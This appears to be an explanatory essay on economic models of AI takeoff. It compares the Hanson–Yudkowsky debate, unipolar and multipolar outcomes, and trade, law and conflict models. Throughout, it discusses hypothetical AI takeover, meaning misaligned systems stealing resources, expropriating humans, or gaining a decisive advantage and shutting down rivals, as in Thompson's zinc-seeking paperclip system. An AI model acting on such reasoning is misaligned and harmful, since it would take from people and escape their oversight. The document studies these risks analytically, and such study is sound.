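# Economic models of AI takeoff with many powers or one, and the incentives to cooperate

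## The question, the terms and where the dispute began

Economic models of AI takeoff use incentives to work out how very capable AI systems and their makers would treat everyone else. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks. Much of the writing on the dangers of superintelligence is about what it would want. The economic approach takes the system's goal as fixed and examines what it would choose to do. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and therefore needs zinc, which people own. The system can pay the market price for the zinc or steal it. Because it gives human welfare no weight, it will pay only if paying leaves it with more in the end.

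That system is an extreme case of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If advanced AI systems want resources that others hold, what would make them buy rather than take, and does the answer change with the number of powers and the speed of change? Writers on the subject often conflate how fast takeoff goes, how many powers remain at the end of it, and whether people are parties to the bargains those powers strike. A claim about one of these implies much less about the others than it seems to.

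### How fast

The simplest way to measure takeoff is by how long it lasts. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The usual measure now is economic, and was proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2018. A takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows roughly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Even a gradual takeoff therefore involves growth more than six times as fast as today's, and the growth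 is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time. This is one reason to prefer "gradual" to the older label "slow". Another, argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, is that "slow" confuses how smooth the change is with how long it takes.

A takeoff can fail this measure's test for being gradual even if AI grows at a steady rate. Suppose AI produces 0.003 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. After four years total output is up by about 43 percent, and in the fifth year it nearly triples. This takeoff fails the test because AI is too small to noticeably affect total output until just before it dominates the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point in general terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects disaster, objects more bluntly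 in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He thinks output statistics would give no warning, because he expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. One reason he gives is that regulation will keep useful but weaker systems out of the economy.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and materials would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. This measure has the advantage of bearing directly on power, since weapons are physical technology too.

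### How many powers

In a unipolar outcome, one actor is strong enough to dictate to all others, while in a multipolar outcome, several actors of comparable power shape what happens. A multipolar world could become unipolar if one actor gained what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination.

This standard is very demanding, and history offers no clean case of it. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) and other readers of Bostrom's chapter discussed some candidates. One was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each of which had millions of people and fell to a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Another candidate was the United States in 1945, when it was the only state with atomic bombs. But the Soviet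 Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing, so the destruction of a few more cities might not have defeated it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside it could easily have seized its advantage for themselves. In the same discussion, Christiano roughly estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive, and would have a modest share of world output if it became ten thousand times more productive.

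It is tempting to assume that a fast takeoff leaves one power and a gradual one leaves many. The two can come apart:

| | One power at the end | Several powers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual takeoff** | A firm or state adds to its lead year after year until nobody can resist it | Many firms and states improve together, and markets and politics settle the outcome |
| **Fast takeoff** | One system outgrows the rest of the world before anyone can respond | The whole economy doubles within months, with no project far ahead of the others |

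The economist Robin Hanson holds the view in the bottom right-hand cell, though commentators often put him in the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten describes him as expecting a gradual takeoff over decades. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls it inaccurate to say that he expected slow growth, because he has argued that machine intelligence could double output in a matter of months. But he denied that one project would leave the others behind.

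A small model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein makes the separation exact. Two AI systems each need a takeoff time *T* before they can act, and the second starts later than the first by a lag *L*. Preparing an attack takes *A* and preparing a defence takes *D*. The first system can strike at time *T* + *A*, and the second has its defence ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. A single power remains if the strike comes first:

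*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which reduces to *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time cancels out of the calculation. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the defence is ready at 18 and the probability of a single power is about 0.3 percent. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and the same defence time, a single power is almost certain.

The result assumes that both systems take equally long to take off and that the first attacks as soon as it can. An economist would want an argument for the second assumption. Speed can still matter, though. If more capable systems prepare attacks and defences in days while the lag between projects stays at some months, the lag is long enough for the leader to win. Cotra similarly writes that a six-month lead in AI might turn into a lead of centuries in weapons. So speed does not determine the number of powers, but it can change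 how much advantage a given head start gives.

### Who bargains with whom

Peace among many AI powers would not guarantee peace with people. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state had a seat. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think several powers would be safer for humanity than one. If each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, there is a one-in-ten chance that a single winner would be on humanity's side, whereas a large population of systems would include about a tenth that were. They concede that people could become civilian casualties if the powers fight. Whether a friendly tenth would be enough depends on what people and their allies could offer or threaten, which the number of powers does not determine. In one of Thompson's cases, even a single all-powerful system has reason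 to leave people something, because it wants them to keep producing.

The models also differ in who the powers are. In some, they are developers, the firms and states that build AI and compete over it. Developers choose between racing, which means developing AI at full speed, and pacing, which means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work. In other models, the powers are AI systems that act for themselves, like Thompson's zinc-seeking system. Results about developers do not necessarily apply to AI systems. For example, Christiano thought in 2014 that an economically dominant AI firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources and get away with it. This is persuasive for a company that has offices and staff and is subject to a government, but much less so for an AI system that no government can reach.

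### Four ideas from economics

When the front row stands up at a concert, each row behind it stands in order to see. Everyone ends up with sore feet and no better view, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Standing is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone in it.

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later is worth now; the closer to 1, the more patient the player. Take the owner of an orchard who can pick fruit every year or fell the trees and sell the timber for as much as five harvests bring in. If the discount factor is *δ*, a harvest now and one every year after that are together worth

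1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*)

harvests today. At *δ* = 0.9 that comes to 10, and the owner keeps the trees. At *δ* = 0.5 it comes to 2, and the owner fells them. The break-even point is 0.8. A yearly risk that fire will end the harvests works just as impatience does, so an owner who cares a great deal about the future may still reach for the axe if the future looks unsafe. Put people in the place of the trees and this is close to the choice that a dominant AI system faces in Thompson's model.

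A lawyer types a contract in one hour, and her assistant needs two. She is better at both law and typing, so she has the *absolute advantage* in both. But an hour of her legal work brings in £200, while an hour of the assistant's time would earn £15 elsewhere. The contract therefore costs £200 of other work if she types it and £30 if he does. He has the *comparative advantage* in typing because he gives up less of other goods to do it, even though he is worse at both tasks. This is why economists expect the weak to have something to sell to the strong. However, comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no dealings at all. It doesn't show that trade is better than theft, and it doesn't set a lower limit on the assistant's wage.

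A *commitment problem* arises when two sides prefer a bargain to conflict, but the bargain fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose the founder of a small firm has a junior partner who is steadily taking over the clients. Both would rather go on sharing the profits than go to court. The junior partner promises to keep sharing, and may mean it, but in two years he will hold all the clients and no longer need her. The founder expects this, so she sues now, while she can still win. Neither of them is confused or malicious. The bargain fails because the junior partner is gaining power and his promise cannot bind him once he has it.

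### Where the dispute began

The argument began on a blog in November 2008, when Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky believed that a self-improving AI could do what no company of toolmakers had done, and the two debated this in a long series of posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

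Some of the confusions described above were already present in the first week. Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor outruns the rest, and called them "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than every other might still leave people in peace if it had the right goals, so strength and friendliness needed separate names. Hanson reworded his post. Two weeks later he wrote that the hardest part of Yudkowsky's position to believe was the timescale, which was far shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time rivals need to react. For these two, at least, the dispute about speed was mostly about whether rivals would still be able to compete with the leader.

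Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated the number of powers as a separate subject, with one chapter on decisive strategic advantage and another on multipolar scenarios. As the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 17* explain, it may be enough to know what a single power wants and can do, but with several powers one must also know how they will respond to each other, which economics and game theory study. Christiano later took over the case for gradual change, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

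The debate has since produced four main views. Hanson expects many powers to grow quickly together, with trade and law holding them together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear that a single system could get so far ahead that it doesn't need to bargain with anyone. Thompson argues that even an AI indifferent to human welfare would often do better by trading with people or taxing them than by taking everything they have, provided that people can punish it or flee to a rival, or that the AI is patient. The fourth view is the most pessimistic one about a world with many powers. It holds that AI systems may well keep their bargains with one another while people, who have little to sell and no way to punish anyone, lose what they have.

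## The case for many powers held together by trade and law

Besides his claim about shared growth, Hanson claims that AIs which rely on property and contract law to deal with one another will leave people's property alone. Either claim could be true without the other, since many powers might grow together and still agree to take everything people own, and a single dominant power might choose to keep the law.

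### Growth that spreads

Hanson begins with the long history of growth, arguing in Hanson and Yudkowsky that a much faster kind of growth has begun perhaps four times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He extrapolated that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century, and that output would then double every week to month. In *AI Risk Again*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he instead expects the economy to double every few months or faster, after a transition of roughly a decade. He told Yudkowsky that theGDP pattern had a probability of between a quarter and a half of breaking.

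The number of powers depends less on the pace of these jumps than on who shared in them. Hanson accepts that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single innovation, but he says large parts of the world then grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. In earlier posts, though, he wrote that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, that humans displaced chimps, and that farmers displaced hunters. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced less lopsided results because information had begun to leak more easily between competitors, partly thanks to shared standards.

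If leaks are the explanation, they help only those who can use what leaks. France could copy Britain's steam engines, but chimps couldn't copy human language. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, people would find it enormously difficult to apply them to human brains. Growth shared among AI systems could therefore leave people behind, much as humans left chimps behind, unless people own part of what is growing.

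Hanson's best example of a project that should have pulled far ahead of its rivals is the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, much like the imaginary UberTool's business plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped them much. A useful tool needs a few large insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

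A project that depends on others for so much can't easily keep its gains to itself. As Yudkowsky noted, someone in Engelbart's position still has to buy chips from a chip maker and electricity from a utility, and can't improve either. When firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers also gain, and they can sell to its rivals too. Hanson lists this interdependence among the factors that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, along with leaks, common standards and room for competitors to settle in different niches. He also lists factors that widen the gap. Quality may depend on a few crucial choices, past wins may help a firm win again, or someone may be able to grab a resource for much less than it is worth. Applying the list to AI therefore requires a judgement about which factors will be strongest. Yudkowsky thinks a system able to make its own parts and do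 its own research would no longer need suppliers.

Hanson argues that one small project could overtake the world only if several unusual things happened together. The project must find an extremely potent innovation, keep rivals from using it while the project grows, and manage the enormous organisation that results. The system must also be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. In 2008 he put the chance of a single system suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 Quillette essay, he still gave such a scenario much less than 1 percent. That figure may be too low because the conditions may not be independent. A system that became much better at research might well become better at secrecy and management too.

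In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he would take seriously, as reasons to change his view, examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. The measured gaps between today's AI developers are also relevant.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument that doesn't require AI to consist of many traded parts. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse. If the task is valuable, the slightly worse system will already be earning money, and other developers will be spending heavily to beat it. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, with few easy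 gains left for a newcomer. One objection is that humans took over the planet with brains not very different from those of chimps. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so a small change could bring a large jump, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start. His argument supports smooth progress better than it supports equality among powers, because a leader could improve smoothly and still stay ahead.

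### Why AIs might respect people's property

Large organisations are already much more powerful than individuals, and in Hanson's view smarter. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, an Overcoming Bias post from 2017, he points out that people mostly keep firms, cities and nations under control through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving their actions in advance or knowing their motives in detail. Someone harmed by a rogue firm can sue it or stop dealing with it, and others may punish it informally or shut it out of political coalitions.

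Hanson expects the same methods to work on AI. In the Quillette essay he calls the most likely outcome "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push the organisations to make their AIs behave. Control would be imperfect. The people who run organisations already take some benefits for themselves at the owners' expense, and AIs in their place might take more. Hanson thinks people could tolerate two to four times today's level of this. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but the rest of the world would get by because each venture would be only a small part of it.

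This does not cover a coalition of AIs strong enough to take everything people own. Hanson's answer to that danger began in a 1994 essay about *uploads*, human minds copied into computers. He asked what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. They could perhaps do it, but blond people might be the victims next week, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. He develops the argument in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias. A mass seizure is hard to organise, and success makes the next one easier, so everyone who joins has more reason to fear being a later victim. Victims with ties throughout society will also hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims instead. Hanson thinks this is why working adults don't rob the retired, although they could.

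The deterrent could be strong even if people were poor. Suppose AIs hold 99 percent of all wealth and people hold 1 percent. Seizing the people's share would make the AIs about 1 percent richer. If victims lose everything, an AI that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse to join the seizure whenever joining raises its own chance of being a later victim by more than about one percentage point. But the deterrent fails if every AI is confident that only people will ever be victims, because the added risk is then close to zero and even a 1 percent gain is worth taking.

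Hanson in effect advises blurring that line. He would let uploads live and work with ordinary people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He warns against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for contract and property rights for AIs on related grounds. The fear of being next also comes up in Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

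In *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people should judge future AIs as they would judge a new country if they had to leave their own. They would look for good things to buy and protection against theft, rather than compare countries' answers to a survey of values. If they were retiring, they would worry less about whether the locals valued their skills. Similarly, Hanson thinks that while AIs are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones to have around are capable, law-abiding partners. Later, when people have little to sell, they mainly need AIs to respect their property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with people, he expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a vast and rich economy.

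One weakness of the comparison with retirement is that most workers expect to be old one day and so have a selfish reason to protect the old, but no AI expects to become human. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls *ems*. He replies that ems will retire too, and that retired ems will be vulnerable in similar ways to people. That is plausible for copies of human minds, but less so for an AI that its makers keep updating and that never retires.

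*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that law protects the weak as long as a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. That commitment may survive the arrival of AI if it comes from incentives that any agent would have, but it may not if it comes from human empathy or conformism. Hanson firmly favors the explanation based on incentives. In the Quillette essay, he says economists think that what keeps most people from breaking the law or starting revolutions is mainly fear of punishment and disapproval, not goodness.

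In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib in June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he estimated, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. The formula is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where *n* is the number of generations in a year, and it gives 40 percent at about 100 generations. If each generation were ten times safer, the yearly chance would still be about 5 percent. Hanson replied that he was offering less reassurance than Caplan thought. He had called it a "reasonable hope" that people would become the retirees of the new world, and he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last a year or two. Caplan asked again whether his calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

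The best reply may be that the risk in each generation depends on what happened in earlier ones. A law that has lasted a hundred generations is probably sturdier than a new one, so the risk might fall with time. It might also rise as people's share of the economy shrinks and fewer ems deal with them.

Hanson also acknowledges that law protects people's property but not their earnings. In the Quillette essay he divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of the things AIs need, and everyone else, which today means almost everyone. In a sudden shift to an AI economy, this last group would lose most of their wealth, including the ability to earn a living, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He suggests that people buy insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He also favours strong enforcement of contracts in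 which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve old loyalties, though he concedes in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2* that this may not work in every scenario. His argument also depends on there being many powers. He wrote in 2017 that if one system outgrew the rest of the world combined, law, competition, norms and politics might not hold it in check, and safety would depend more on its initial design.

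### What trade does to the risk of war

Property law works less well between powers that no court can compel. States are in that position, and people have long hoped that trade would keep the peace among them by making war expensive. The *opportunity cost* of a war is what a country gives up by fighting it, including the trade that peace would have allowed.

Trade between two powers can deter war, but the deterrent weakens if the attacker can replace that trade elsewhere. Suppose two powers each gain 10 a year from trading with each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, that trade is worth 100 to each of them today. One of them could seize assets worth 60 from the other at a cost of 15 in fighting. It would gain 45 but lose trade worth 100, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose a third power starts selling similar goods and could replace all but 2 of the yearly gain. The attacker would then lose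 only 20 in trade, so attacking would leave it 25 better off.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, built both effects into a model and tested it on half a century of conflicts. In their model, two countries have a dispute and bargain over it. War would leave them worse off in total, but each leader knows more than the other about how his own country would fare in one. Each is tempted to exaggerate how well he would do, in order to win concessions. The less a war would cost, the more often this temptation wrecks the talks. For two similar countries, the chance that a dispute escalates is approximately

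1 − (*L*/*V*)²

where *L* is the share of welfare that war would destroy and *V* measures how much the leaders don't know about each other. If *V* is 0.2 and *L* is 0.1, the chance is 75 percent. If extra trade between the two countries raises *L* to 0.15, it falls to 44 percent. Trade with other countries has the opposite effect, because a country that gets more of its goods from elsewhere suffers less when the war disrupts production at home and in the enemy's country.

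The data cover pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, with one observation per pair per year. Martin and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a state at least displayed force, for example by mobilising or by violating a border. Of 536,381 observations, 2,390 were conflicts (0.45 percent), and 453 of those belonged to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. The economists first checked that conflict reduces trade. During a conflict, trade between the two countries fell about 22 percent below its expected level, or about 38 percent when they measured it relative to imports from the United States. Trade stayed low for at least ten years. The cost of trading with everyone else did not rise significantly, so countries could turn to other partners.

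As predicted, countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, and countries more open to the rest of the world were more likely to. Countries that trade a lot may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the economists controlled for other causes of conflict and for any fixed features of each pair. They also used instrumental variables to isolate changes in trade that conflict did not cause. Thirty years of globalisation had increased both kinds of trade. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the net effect was a rise of around 20 percent in the probability of conflict, which would turn a yearly risk of 1 percent into 1.2 percent. For distant countries, the probability hardly changed.

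Other studies disagree about whether trade reduces war. Martin and colleagues cite many that found less conflict between trading partners, and some by the political scientist Katherine Barbieri that found more. They point out that Barbieri did not control for distance, even though neighbours both trade more and fight more. In *Civil Wars and International Trade* (2008), the same three economists also found mixed effects: openness to foreign trade may deter the most severe civil wars but increase the risk of smaller ones.

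For a world of many AI powers, the number of powers turns out to matter a great deal. With *R* identical countries, the model implies that cheaper trade all round makes war more likely between any two of them if

(*λ*/(*σ* − 1) − *τ*ₘ) × (*R* − 2) > *τ*ᵦ

Here *λ* is the fraction of productive labour that the war destroys, and *σ* is higher when one country's goods can more easily replace another's. The war raises the cost of trading with the enemy by *τ*ᵦ and with everyone else by *τ*ₘ. Suppose a war destroys 10 percent of labour, *σ* is 5, trade with the enemy becomes 20 percent more expensive and other trade is unaffected. The left side is then 0.025 × (*R* − 2), which exceeds 0.20 once there are more than ten powers. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same pattern holds with others. With two powers, or a world divided into two blocs, the left side is zero, so trade always makes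 war less likely. A large population of trading AI powers might therefore have fewer all-out wars and more wars between pairs.

The model assumes that trading partners can partly replace one another. Martin and colleagues say the result may reverse for goods that have to be used together, such as components. Hanson's supply chains therefore matter for peace as well as for growth. If each power makes a part that nobody else can make, an attack on any of them hurts everyone, including the attacker. But AI could make partners easier to replace, because a power that could redesign a missing part within days would not need any particular supplier for long.

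People are vulnerable in such a world because trade protects a potential victim only as far as the victim has something to sell. An AI power would lose little by attacking people who sold little. They would be safer if rival AIs competed for human producers. In the model, countries are also roughly equal, and the winner of a war gains less than the loser loses. Martin and colleagues note that if the winner could keep the gains from trade for itself, more trade might increase the incentive to attack. An AI power could keep those gains if it could take over a neighbour's factories and run them just as well.

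### Rivalry without a ruler

If neither law nor trade restrains them, rivals may still coexist because none can finish off the others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when this is possible in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). By anarchy he did not mean chaos. He meant a system in which rivals seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting, and its share of the total depends on how much it fights. If two sides put in fighting efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂, the first side's share is

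*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose the stronger side puts in four times as much effort. At *m* = 0.5, the two sides' shares are in the ratio of the square roots of 4 and 1, or 2 to 1, so the stronger side gets two thirds. At *m* = 2, the ratio of their squares is 16 to 1, so the stronger side gets 16/17, or about 94 percent.

Whatever a side wins in one round pays for its efforts in the next. If both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, then the ratio of their resources is raised to the power *m* in every round. Starting from 4 to 1, or 80 percent for the stronger side, its share goes as follows:

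| *m* | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

When *m* is below 1, the weaker side catches up and the rivalry is stable. When *m* is above 1, the gap grows until one side dominates, even if the two start out nearly equal. At *m* = 2, an edge of 1 percent becomes 3.6 to 1 after seven rounds and more than 26,000 to 1 after ten.

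Hirshleifer's other condition is that each rival keeps enough income to survive, and fighting can consume a great deal. In the simplest version of the model, two equal rivals each devote a fraction *m*/(2 − *m*) of their resources to fighting, which is a third at *m* = 0.5 and nearly everything as *m* approaches 1. The fraction rises with the number of rivals, reaching 47 percent for ten equal rivals at *m* = 0.5. So a multipolar world can be stable but miserable. Those who need the most resources to live would be the first to fail to survive, and people need food and breathable air, which AI systems do not.

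The model seriously errs in leaving out alliances, because weak states have often joined forces against the strongest one. It also treats *m* as given, although in practice weapons change it. Trenches and machine guns kept *m* low on the Western Front in the First World War, where enormous efforts won little ground. For AI powers, well-hidden or widely scattered computing hardware would keep *m* low, much as quick defences prevent a single winner in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. A cyberattack that worked against many targets at once would raise it. Cannon raised it in fifteenth-century Europe by breaking the castle walls that had let barons defy their kings, and many barons lost their independence.

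## The case for a single system that no one can bargain with

Law, trade and fear of retaliation restrain a strong power only while others can still hurt it or refuse it something it needs. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that can substantially improve its own design to grow past that point before anyone reacts. How it then treated people would depend only on its goals.

### A mind that redesigns itself

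Yudkowsky uses compound interest to explain why he doesn't expect AI to follow past trends (Hanson and Yudkowsky). If a bond pays £10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the total she has received grows by £10 each year. If she buys more bonds with it, she earns interest on the interest and her wealth grows exponentially. Evolution improved brains, but better brains did not make evolution work any better. People used their brains to accumulate knowledge, which helped them find more, but their brains stayed roughly the same. If an AI could rewrite its own design, each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

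An AI that can improve itself will not necessarily keep getting better. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run one on its own code, and it may become 50 percent faster, but repeating the process brings no further improvement. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving systems will nearly always either stall like this or improve explosively, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

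*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a number from nuclear physics to separate the cases. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, *k* can stand for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, the process runs out. By the same sum as for the orchard's harvests, one initial improvement grows into a total of 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999, while at *k* = 1.001 the total has no limit.

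The speed depends on how long each round of improvement takes. At *k* = 1.001, the number of improvements per round doubles every 693 rounds, which is 13 years if a round lasts a week and 29 days if it lasts an hour. The first artificial reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. Its output took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Without them, at the same *k*, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

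Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to look for improvements that work quickly, such as better code, before any that need new chip factories. An improvement that multiplies capability by 1.001 every hour beats one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, because the hourly gains compound to a factor of about 6,300. The expectation of such quick gains may be the most doubtful part of the argument, because developers today improve their systems mostly through training runs that last weeks or months, which work more like the delayed neutrons. AI already helps with the research, but according to Der Spiegel (2026), the AI company Anthropic wrote that systems capable of the full loop did not yet exist, though they might arrive before most institutions were prepared.

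Hanson objects that the loop leaves out too much. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and total output has usually grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores the rest, including diminishing returns, can produce a model that accelerates to infinity. In the comments on *sustained strong recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, Hanson calls it an open question which AIs would have such strong feedback.

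A simple equation shows what they disagree about. Let *y* be an AI's capability, and let it grow at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵖ

where *p* measures how strongly capability speeds its own growth. At *p* = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, or would if physics allowed it. Below 1, growth continues, but its percentage rate falls. Steady exponential growth needs *p* to be exactly 1, which sounds like a very narrow target. But nearby values give similar results for quite a while. Starting from 1, capability after five units of time is 87 at *p* = 0.95, 148 at *p* = 1 and 315 at *p* = 1.05. The last of these runs off to infinity at time 20, yet it looks fairly ordinary while capability grows a hundredfold. A takeoff could therefore be gradual for long enough to matter without any remarkable coincidence.

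In *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or explode. One reader objected that he couldn't call steady growth unlikely while also saying that no mathematics could predict the AI's path. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without being able to plot its course. That answer is fair only if steady growth does require a similarly narrow range of conditions.

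### Whether the returns run out

In many search problems, each further step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. An AI facing such diminishing returns would soon stall, even if it cleverly used each gain to improve itself. Yudkowsky's main evidence against such a stall is human evolution. Natural selection, a blind process, worked in much the same way throughout, and there is no sign that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before. He also points out that people think badly. Most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so evolution probably stopped well short of the best possible design. He sees no reason for progress to suddenly become harder just above the human level.

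Hanson replied that finding flaws is much easier than fixing them. He can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Yudkowsky guessed that scientists would do the thinking part of their work at least a thousand times faster if they stopped chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas, but most of the difficulty is in knowing which ideas are silly.

Yudkowsky discusses another explanation for the evidence from evolution, which is that humans may have pulled away from chimps largely because they became able to pass knowledge from one generation to the next. Such a gain happens only once, and an AI that has learned from human writing already has much of it. So the fossil record is decent evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time humans evolved, but weak evidence about what happens beyond humans.

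### Why one project would keep its gains

Even explosive growth need not produce a single power if the gains spread to rivals, as Hanson expects them to. Yudkowsky agrees that gains spread between countries. China was growing faster than Australia, at about 8 percent a year compared with 3 percent, because it could easily import what others had already discovered.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be like separate species. He expected that programs with different designs could not share what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, if each had formed its own concept of an apple, would need a common language to exchange thoughts about apples. By 2013 he was less sure. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers published their code, and Hanson had argued that successful techniques would drive out much of the variety in design. Hanson has been largely right.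 Most leading language models now share one basic design, the transformer, and developers can train one model on the output of another.

But a project that can share its discoveries may not want to. Stephen King sells his novels because hundreds of thousands of readers will pay far more for them than he would gain by keeping them to himself. A discovery that gives its owner control of the world is worth more than any buyer could offer. Yudkowsky imagines one that takes five seconds to exploit. Its owner would do better to use it than to sell it to a rival for a billion dollars. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this case plausible, but he thinks a seven-day lead could grow wide enough for the leader to shut its competitors down.

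Hanson found growth on this scale hard to believe. He argued that an AI would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world in about a week. He put this at sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that people would first spend years bringing the AI to the critical point. It would then need only another two to six orders of magnitude to develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and much of the remaining growth would come after that. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the takeoff lasted two years.

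Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The Manhattan Project supports both views. It hid the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, but Soviet spies had details of the design before the first test.

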